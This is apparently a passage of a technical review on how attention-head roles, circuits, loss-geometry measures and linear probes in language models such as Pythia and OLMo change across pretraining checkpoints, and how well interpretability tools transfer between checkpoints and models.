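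Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that these heads were easier to form. They replaced each key with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

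k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own s between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, the key at "sat" can contain information about "cat" without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never did, and models with two or more layers went through it earlier. Smeared keys help with any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not completely isolate induction.

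Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the largest models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledged that the transition might be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. Like induction heads, heads that attend along grammatical links in masked models can form quite suddenly.

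This transition is hard to date precisely in Pythia because only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The date also depends on whether researchers count induction heads or induction features. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder for Pythia 6.9B, most induction features appeared long after induction heads usually form. One head can serve many different repeated tokens, so its output may separate into dictionary features only later.

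### Induction heads that turn into task heads

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which the model works out a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, the correct completion of "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small". Certain heads carry a representation of the task, known as a function vector. Adding the vector for this task to the model's computation can make the model produce opposites even when the prompt has no useful examples.

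*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token induction would predict, measured on repeated random sequences. To calculate its function-vector score, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The score is how much this replacement raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.15 gives a score of 0.10.

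They then followed both scores across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction, partly because function-vector scores were low in every head when induction heads formed.

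Yin and Steinhardt consider whether induction is a stepping stone that a better mechanism later replaces, or whether the head continues to do induction alongside other work, which lowers its induction score. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2 per cent by induction score still greatly impaired few-shot learning. This is weak evidence against the second explanation, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and many of the removed heads may still have been doing some induction.

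In the finished models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

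Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contributed to this early improvement, but they ablated heads only in finished models. Their finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning may therefore not hold earlier in training, such as at step 5,000.

### The same algorithm in different heads

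*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a whole circuit survives such changes. The study measured the behaviour of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. It used four simple tasks, each with a corrupted prompt that changes the answer.

| Task | Prompt | Expected | Change in the corrupted prompt |
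|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | A name of the other gender |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or higher | The war starts in 1701 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "key" instead of "keys" |

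At each of the 154 checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues treated the model as a network of heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later one. They estimated each edge's importance with integrated gradients, the method described earlier for crosscoder features. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when every other edge carried activations from the corrupted prompt. The search covered at most 5 per cent of all edges. Circuits found before the model could do the task were not very meaningful.

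Most models learned a given task after about the same number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned the indirect-object task more slowly than mid-sized ones. The heads that the tasks depend on also formed at similar times across models. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

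These heads did not keep their functions, although the model's performance remained stable. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, after less than a tenth of the run. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head, a type of head that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Near the end of training, it lost this function just as head 0 in layer 11 gained it.

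To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia 160M solves the indirect-object task. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads separately lower the score of the repeated name. Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads in the first step.

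They then measured how much of the computation went through each step. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads but let the change reach the output only through the name movers. They divided this effect by the effect of ablating every head that feeds into the name movers. If the first ablation lowers the score by 3 and the second by 5, the S-inhibition heads account for 60 per cent. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for name movers and copy-suppression heads together. None shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

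This is good evidence that the roles persist when the heads performing them change, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one of the four tasks and in one family of models. They also derived the three steps from the finished model and began measuring only when all the types of head were in place, so they could not have detected a different algorithm earlier in training. With a share of 50 per cent, other heads account for half the effect.

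For all four tasks, the similarity between circuits at two checkpoints was the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two four-component circuits that share three components have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. Circuits were more stable in larger models by this measure, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks.

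### What this means for a monitor

Suppose a safety team had identified head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia 160M as a name mover at 10 billion tokens and tracked the behaviour through that head alone. By 30 billion tokens, the monitor would no longer have detected the behaviour, although the model still performed the task. When a head moves from induction to function vectors, it stays active, but the monitor's label for it becomes outdated.

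A safer monitor would score every head for the function at each checkpoint, which is feasible in a model with 144 heads. But adding up the scores is not enough. The total successor score in Tigges and colleagues' circuits eventually fell while performance on the greater-than task did not, perhaps because fewer heads were each having a larger effect. The monitor would also need to repeat the ablations, and it would cover only functions that someone had already written a test for.

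Head numbers are even less useful for comparing runs, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable and a different random seed can put the same function in a different head. The point in training at which a function emerges may be more consistent between runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of Pythia 14M.

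### Factual recall in OLMo

The circuits for factual recall appear less stable. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) examined OLMo 7B at 39 evenly spaced checkpoints from 20 to 838 billion tokens and again at the end of training, after 2.7 trillion. The prompts covered 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each predicted token, the study traced the largest contributions back through the network and recorded which heads and MLPs they passed through. This is weaker evidence that a component matters than an ablation effect, but patching activations at 40 checkpoints would have taken too much compute.

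Each head was assigned the broadest role for which it passed a 10 per cent threshold. A general head was active on more than 10 per cent of all tokens. An entity head passed the threshold only for subjects and answers, a relation head only for answers to one kind of question, such as capitals, and an answer-specific head only for individual facts. The table gives the number of heads in each role and the average chance that a head kept its role until the next checkpoint. The entity and inactive counts are derived from the totals.

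| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

If each type of head had a constant chance of changing roles, a general head would keep its role for about 20 checkpoints (about 420 billion tokens) and an answer-specific head for about two (about 40 billion). Heads in the middle layers changed roles less often than those near the input or output.

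The definitions account for some of this difference. Each kind of question had only 12 to 20 facts, so when answers were one token long, a head counted as answer-specific if it took part in just one or two of them. A change on a single fact was enough to alter its role, whereas a general head's score was averaged over every token of every fact. Hakimi and colleagues also note that the answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model. Nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two, so the low overlap is weak evidence of how quickly heads change.

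The 32 MLPs, or feed-forward layers, looked much steadier. All of them took part in producing answers, and most were general throughout. Around 146 to 167 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80 per cent, many switched to relation roles, but MLPs that specialised usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a 90 per cent threshold for MLPs, and that each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so it can look general even if individual neurons are specialised and changing. The result therefore doesn't show that facts stored in MLPs stay in the same neurons.

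OLMo learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. It first reached 80 per cent accuracy on location questions after 104 billion tokens, and on questions about authors, directors and chief executives after 293 billion. Shortly before the 293-billion-token point, the correct name was among the model's ten most likely tokens far more often than it was the most likely one, so the remaining difficulty was mostly in ranking it first.

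Hakimi and colleagues think the delay probably arises because the training data contain many more prominent people than places, which leaves more candidates to choose between. The location group also includes questions about official languages and sports, which have few possible answers. The delay may therefore reflect the number of plausible answers and how often each fact occurs in the training text, not a difference between places and people as such.

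### The local learning coefficient

The studies of heads so far all looked for functions chosen in advance. Researchers can use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to detect changes without choosing a function first, because it measures how freely the weights can move before the loss rises. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

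Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is less than ε above the current loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. These examples have one or two weights, u and v, with the current setting at zero:

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | Interval of width 2√ε | 1/2 |
| 100u² | Interval of width 0.2√ε | 1/2 |
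| u⁴ | Interval of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | Disc of area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Strip with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |

The second valley is ten times narrower than the first but has the same λ, so the LLC doesn't just measure steepness. In the last row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights count as one. A low LLC means the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss, and researchers read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

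Nobody can calculate these volumes for a language model, so researchers sample nearby weights w around the current weights w* and measure the average rise in loss ℓ:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

The sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where nβ sets how strongly sampling favours low loss and γ keeps the samples close to w*. For ℓ = u² and negligible γ, the samples have variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, as in the table.

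In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked this coefficient for each head during training by varying that head's weights and holding all others fixed. Their model was a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the head types the researchers had identified separately. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, while second-layer heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

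They could also measure the loss on different kinds of text. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. As this difference had suggested, ablating that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and code-like structure the most. Another comparison suggested that some first-layer heads had moved from predicting short sequences to helping a second-layer head match nested brackets, and ablations supported this too.

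The LLC thus helped locate the changes, but ablations and examples were needed to identify what had changed. The estimates also have a weak theoretical basis during training, because the method assumes that the current weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which they probably are not. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the estimates' ranking of heads more than their exact values.

In later work beyond toy models, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters across training (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*). Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress without raising the loss. When compression meant storing weights at lower precision, the relationship was linear over much of training. These results help support the LLC estimates, which can't be checked directly because the true LLC of a large transformer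 is unknown. However, a single estimate for a whole model cannot show which part changed.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used ablations and similar interventions on individual components of the pretrained model Pythia 1B to find its circuit for matching brackets. They then measured the loss geometry of all 128 heads and 16 MLPs at all 154 checkpoints. With its usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the current weights. Ji and colleagues restricted sampling to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

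Ji and colleagues also tracked the Fisher trace, which measures how sharply predictions change when a component's weights move slightly. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the component. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the Fisher trace is better evidence that something is changing than of which head is responsible. Two related measures were more informative about individual components, but one of them did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed. The team also measured the geometry on bracket sequences, so their test started from a chosen task. An alarm based on the local learning coefficient (LLC) for unexpected changes in particular heads remains unproven in a large model.

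### The logit lens across checkpoints

The logit lens is a simpler way to see a model's computation change. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and readout matrix. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary without training a probe. After the last layer, the result is exactly the model's output.

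*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a web tool that shows these readings across training, including 38 checkpoints of Pythia 70M. At step 64, five very common tokens, such as the comma and "the", made up 67 per cent of the top predictions across all layers and positions in 16 prompts, and by step 512 their share had fallen to 36 per cent. In the finished model, the top prediction for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" was "business" after layer 3, "capital" after layer 4 and "Tokyo" after layers 5 and 6.

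"Tokyo" first became the model's top prediction at step 8,000, but it ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Its probability was 0.030 at step 32,000 and 0.082 at the end, so small changes in competing tokens could displace it. A token's first top ranking is therefore an unreliable sign of when a model learned the fact. By that measure, Pythia 160M learned it at step 32,000, after four times as many steps as the smaller model. Pythia 160M also ranked "Paris" first for the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000, but third by the end. These are last-layer predictions, so they do not show that the information disappeared from earlier layers.

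Okada and colleagues warn that readings from intermediate layers can be brittle. At early checkpoints, He and colleagues also found that the readout lags behind the hidden states. The lens can therefore miss information that a fitted probe would find.

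## Tools fitted at one checkpoint and used at another

A pretraining monitor has to work on checkpoints that do not exist when it is built. This is forward transfer, in which a researcher fits a tool at one checkpoint and uses it unchanged at a later one. In backward transfer, the researcher applies a tool fitted on the finished model to earlier checkpoints, for example to trace a known finding back through training. Published tests cover forward transfer far better than backward transfer.

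### Predicting task success during training

In the most systematic forward test, the probe predicts a model's behaviour rather than reading a concept. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that retrained RoBERTa, describe it in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They wanted to estimate benchmark scores during training without waiting for the model to write out its answers. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. The model answered each training question eight times, and the probe learned to predict the share of correct answers using only the model's activations on the question, before any answer. To calculate AUROC, they counted a question as solved if at least half of the answers were correct.

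They compared four predictors at step 800,000 of OLMo 3 7B.

| Predictor | What it does | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss fit | Predicts success from the model's loss on the prompt | 0.580 |
| Linear probe | Fits a linear regression at each layer and averages the predictions | 0.581 |
| LoRA probe | Adds small trained weights to the model itself | 0.676 |
| Submodel probe | Runs a small transformer that reads every layer | 0.789 |

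The submodel probe keeps its own running vectors Z, and at each layer k it adds a projection of the model's hidden states H:

Zₖ = Decoderₖ(Zₖ₋₁ + WₖHₖ)

It can therefore combine information from different layers and from every token of the question. It still reached 0.773 with access to only the first 16 of the 32 layers, but only 0.701 with the first eight.

Liu and colleagues then reused each probe on later checkpoints. For the probes from step 200,000, the table shows the performance lost through reuse, measured as the difference between the old probe and one refitted at the checkpoint under test.

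| Tested at step | Submodel: old | Submodel: refitted | LoRA: old | LoRA: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.735 | 0.749 | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| 600,000 | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.646 | 0.710 |
| 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.573 | 0.674 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.674 |

At step 1.4 million, the old submodel probe had lost 0.030, or about a tenth of the refitted probe's advantage over guessing. The drop ranged from 0.011 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 0.067 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. The old LoRA probe had lost about half of the advantage by the same step. On the final checkpoint, the old submodel probe scored 0.751 and the old LoRA probe scored 0.568.

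The submodel probe gave similar results in two other models. In Apertus 8B, a probe fitted at step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the checkpoint at step 2,627,000, where a refitted probe scored 0.786. In OLMo 3 32B, probes from six checkpoints between steps 100,000 and 600,000 scored between 0.747 and 0.769 at step 656,000, and the newest scored only 0.010 higher than the oldest.

Small differences in these figures mean little because the study gives no error bars. One of the six benchmarks, HumanEval, has 64 test questions but counts for a sixth of the average. On MMLU, the probe fitted at step 200,000 scored higher at step 800,000 than the probe refitted there, by 0.680 to 0.674. A refitted probe's score is therefore a noisy estimate of the best achievable score.

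Liu and colleagues attribute the LoRA probe's decline to its design. The probe replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are small trained matrices, and the correction AB suits only the W it was fitted to. This explanation is plausible, but the two probes differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The paper also concludes that the link between hidden states and success is an "invariant property" of the architecture that doesn't depend on specific weights. Its data can't support that, because the first probe in all three models comes about 15 per cent of the way through pretraining, after the period in which directions move fastest. For OLMo 3 7B, the first probe comes at roughly 0.8 trillion tokens, more than 60 times as much text as the model had seen when the first usable persona vector appeared.

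### How much of the score comes from the question

A concept probe predicts a label that stays the same throughout training. A plural noun is plural at every checkpoint, so if an old probe starts to fail, the activations must have changed. But the label for task success depends on both the question and the checkpoint, and it changes as the model learns.

Much of that label can still be predicted from the question alone, because some questions are hard for every checkpoint. Suppose a model solves four questions with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a probe outputs these same numbers based on how hard each question is. The model then gets worse, and the probabilities fall to 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The probe's outputs stay the same and its AUROC is 1 both times, although the model's average probability of solving a question has dropped from 0.5 to 0.35.

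Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this case. They damaged the checkpoint at step 800,000 by adding random noise to every weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the typical size of the weights.

| Checkpoint | True average score | Predicted average | AUROC, probe from step 200,000 | AUROC, probe from step 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
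| Noise 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.757 | 0.776 |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.751 | 0.760 |

With the stronger noise, the true score fell by 0.205 and the predicted score fell by 0.060, less than a third as much, while AUROC hardly changed. The probe's predictions did fall, so it responds somewhat to the model's state, but the pattern suggests that much of its ranking comes from the questions. About four fifths of the pooled test questions come from MMLU, so the averages are weak evidence about the other benchmarks.

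Liu and colleagues see the probe as a low-compute way to detect serious damage early. Whether this works depends on how much the predicted average fluctuates between healthy checkpoints, which the experiment doesn't measure. On Apertus, the predicted probabilities drifted even without damage. The probe fitted at step 400,000 had a mean squared error of 0.080 on its own checkpoint and 0.138 on the last one, where a refitted probe had an error of 0.109.

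A useful control would be to train the same small transformer on the text of the questions, or on activations from an untrained network, to show how well difficulty alone predicts success. The probe could also be scored only on questions whose outcome changed between two checkpoints. Liu and colleagues suggest that in practice a team could train the probe directly on the evaluation questions. That would save time but let the probe memorise which questions are hard, making it less sensitive to changes in the model.

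The probe saves time if its predictions are good enough. One evaluation of the OLMo 3 base model took 0.05 hours with the probe and 0.78 hours with written answers. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, so it reduces the total time after about 12 checkpoints.

The study's most relevant result for concept probes may be that its linear probe scored only 0.581 at the checkpoint where it was fitted, which left almost nothing to transfer. A small transformer did transfer forward successfully, but this doesn't show that a linear direction would transfer equally well.

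Persona vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished OLMo 3, which is more direct evidence about linear directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. Early vectors worked less consistently in Apertus. Vectors for the trait "evil" from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version, although vectors for most other traits still worked.

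### Why backward transfer is harder

At an early checkpoint, the model may not have learned the concept, in which case no tool can detect it. Even if the model has learned it, its directions differ most from the final ones early in training.

Geometry can also make a probe transfer better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. In the earlier example of a direction that gains a new component, the class averages move from ±(2, 0) to ±(2, 2), and the early probe still works on the late checkpoint. The late probe weights both coordinates equally, but the second coordinate contains only noise on the early checkpoint, so the late probe's accuracy there drops to Φ(√2), or 92.1 per cent.

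| Probe fitted on | Tested on early checkpoint | Tested on late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Late checkpoint | 92.1% | 99.8% |

Backward transfer gets worse as the new component gets stronger. If the late averages are ±(2, 6), the late probe relies mostly on the second coordinate and classifies only 73.6 per cent of nouns correctly at the early checkpoint. The early probe still scores 97.7 per cent at the late checkpoint. If a concept lost a component during training, the asymmetry would reverse. But if training usually adds ways of telling two classes apart, a successful forward test will overstate how well a tool works on checkpoints earlier than the one it was fitted on.

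### What is known about backward transfer

No published study seems to have measured how well a concept probe, a dictionary of activation features or a steering vector from a finished model works across earlier pretraining checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who took the readout matrix from one checkpoint and used it in another. The readout has one row per token, so the difference between its rows for "are" and "is" works like a linear probe for whether the verb is plural or singular.

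In Pythia 1B at step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the model's own readout scored the correct verb above the incorrect one in 80.0 per cent of sentences. Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden states raised this to 92.5 per cent.

To see where this gain came from, He and colleagues rebuilt the final readout from their dictionary's features, which gave 90.0 per cent accuracy. Removing the eight features that contributed most lowered accuracy to 48.7 per cent, about chance, while removing random features with similar properties gave 93.1 per cent. So a few directions from the end of training already separated the two verb forms at step 1,000.

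At step 512, a probe could already read the subject's number from Pythia 6.9B's hidden states, but even the best readout from any intermediate checkpoint performed at chance. The hidden states encoded the number along a direction that none of these readouts used.

The readout is also a favourable case because training adjusts it together with the last hidden state, and a mismatch between them immediately raises the loss. A direction that a researcher finds in a middle layer has no similar constraint to keep it stable.

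Probes seem to transfer well between a base model and its post-trained version. Laubrock measured how much d′, the separation between the classes, fell when probes were transferred. For probes applied to the tokens of a text, the average drop across models was at most 0.15 at any depth. A drop of that size would lower the accuracy of a probe with a d′ of 2 from about 84 to 82 per cent. The largest single drop was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2. Probes transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. However, post-training is short compared with pretraining, so these results don't show how poorly a probe might transfer between an early checkpoint and a later one.

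### Carrying a tool through a linear map

When directions differ between two models, a researcher can try to translate the tool from one model to the other. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) translates tools between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each of its 110 ordered pairs has a source model, which the tool comes from, and a target model, which it is translated for.

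The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record the activation at the last token, rescaled to length 1.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the target's activation from the source's. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights.
3. Pass the activations that define the tool through this map, and rebuild the tool from the results.

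They carried three tools. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction ranks the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. The third tool was a probe for whether a film review is positive. For the two directions, they measured success by recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

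E₀ is the result without the tool, and E_own is the result with a tool built in the target model itself. If a direction built in the target model raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2 to 82 per cent, and a direction carried over from another checkpoint raises it from 2 to 42 per cent, recovery is 40 of 80 percentage points, or 50 per cent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
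|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The best map did no worse than the target's own sentiment probe, which scored 89.5 per cent. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to about 102 per cent, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44 per cent.

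### When the map covers the tool

The choice of prompts matters because a regression can fit only the directions along which its data vary. If the source activations have total squared variation s along some direction, ridge regression multiplies the tool's component there by s/(s + λ). Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score c as the tool's length after this shrinkage divided by its original length. For example, suppose a tool is (3, 4) and the prompts have s = 9λ along the first coordinate and s = 0 along the second. The tool shrinks to (2.7, 0), so its coverage is 2.7/5 = 0.54.

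They prove that coverage limits the error if the two models correspond linearly, meaning that the target's activation y equals xA + b plus random noise, where x is the source's activation. For a tool δ, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected tool built in the target satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

The factor κ is at least 1 and grows when the correspondence shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. For refusal, the ordinary questions have a coverage of 0.88, which allows an angle of up to 28 degrees when κ = 1. Adding the relevant prompts raises the coverage to 0.995 and lowers the limit to 6 degrees.

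The experiments fit this account. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was poor because the map was fitted only on questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

Coverage doesn't explain every failure. Among maps fitted on the ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a refusal direction carried over from another model to Phi-3-mini, adding the relevant prompts made recovery worse. Phi-3-mini's own direction also failed when they computed it from activations rescaled to length 1, so the rescaling, which the method requires, was responsible.

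*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also used unlabelled text to transfer linear probes between models, and found that aligning two models better overall does not necessarily make a probe transfer better. This agrees with the coverage account, since a map between models can fit most activations well and still miss the few directions that a tool uses.

### Could a map link checkpoints?

Armstrong and colleagues did not test pretraining checkpoints, so applying their results to them is an inference. Their nearest result comes from four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. With relevant prompts in the map, tools transferred from an instruction-tuned model back to its base model recovered 101 per cent on TruthfulQA, 97 per cent on sentiment and 92 per cent on ARC. These are averages over four model pairs (two for ARC) from a single run.

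Checkpoints of one run are easier to map between than unrelated models because they share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training history. If training had only rotated the residual stream between two checkpoints, a linear map between them would be exact. For checkpoints from late in pretraining, a map would probably work at least as well as it does between model families.

The bound gives no such assurance for early checkpoints. If the early model hardly distinguishes two classes, carrying the tool to that checkpoint shrinks its length ‖δA‖ to nearly zero, which makes κ very large. The carried tool can then be mostly noise even when coverage is 0.99, and rescaling it to length 1 hides how short it was. Researchers should therefore record its length before rescaling.

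A map can also damage a tool that already works. He and colleagues rotated the final readout of Pythia 1B to match the readout from step 1,000 as closely as possible over the whole vocabulary. Accuracy on verb agreement fell from 92.5 to 56.6 per cent. They fitted a rotation to weights, not a regression to activations, but the result shows that the alignment that is best on average can be bad for a particular pair of words.

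Many tools don't need a map between checkpoints. The labels "singular" and "plural" describe the sentences, so a researcher can run the same sentences through an earlier checkpoint and refit the tool there. A map becomes useful when the labelled data are no longer available, a case *Train Once, Transfer Where?* considers, or when the early model cannot produce the text the method needs, as with persona vectors at 4.2 billion tokens.

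A feature dictionary can also be extended to models it wasn't trained on. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four base models with about a billion parameters each, then froze it and attached further models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. The same method could add a new checkpoint during a run without retraining the whole dictionary, which a standard crosscoder can't do. But the new encoder learns to predict which features the original models activate. For an early checkpoint, it might do so from the token's identity, and a late feature would then seem to exist long before the model had formed it. Linear maps carry the same risk, and repeating the procedure on the untrained network would show how large it is.

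### A full transfer matrix

Fitting a tool at each checkpoint and testing it at all of them would settle how far tools transfer. The results form a matrix, with a row for each fitting checkpoint and a column for each test checkpoint. The diagonal shows how probes perform at the checkpoint where they were fitted. Cells for later test checkpoints measure forward transfer, and cells for earlier ones measure backward transfer. The checkpoints should be spaced logarithmically and include step 0, so that the matrix covers the period that Liu and colleagues left out.

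Each cell needs a ceiling. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which moved steering vectors for mathematical reasoning between related models, set the gain from a model's own vectors to 1 and the result without vectors to 0. For a probe fitted at checkpoint s and tested at checkpoint t, the equivalent based on AUROC is

T(s, t) = (AUROC(s, t) − 0.5) / (AUROC(t, t) − 0.5)

If the old probe scores 0.80 and the refitted one 0.95, T is 0.67. If the refitted probe scores near 0.5, or no better than one refitted on the untrained network, the cell should stay empty because there is nothing to transfer. Two probes fitted on separate halves of the data at the same checkpoint would show how much T varies by chance. Each cell should also give accuracy at the old threshold, so that readers can tell a shifted threshold from a changed direction.

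Before trusting a probe's results at other checkpoints, the researcher should check that it works on new kinds of sentence at the checkpoint where it was fitted. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) first checked a probe for true and false statements on the original model, then measured the probe's drift on fine-tuned versions.

Such a matrix takes little extra compute for anyone who has already run a refitting study and saved the activations. The 12-property study of Pythia, for example, fitted probes at 19 checkpoints, and applying every probe to all 19 would fill 361 cells per property and layer without running the model again. Steering vectors need more compute because the model has to generate text for each cell.

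Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, built a similar checkpoint-by-checkpoint matrix for a different purpose. They studied how a student model picks up a preference, such as a favourite animal, from a teacher's output that never mentions it, and used each of 13 checkpoints of Pythia 160M as both teacher and student. Some checkpoints were effective teachers but weak students, and others were weak teachers but effective students. They could not have found this by filling in only one half of the matrix.

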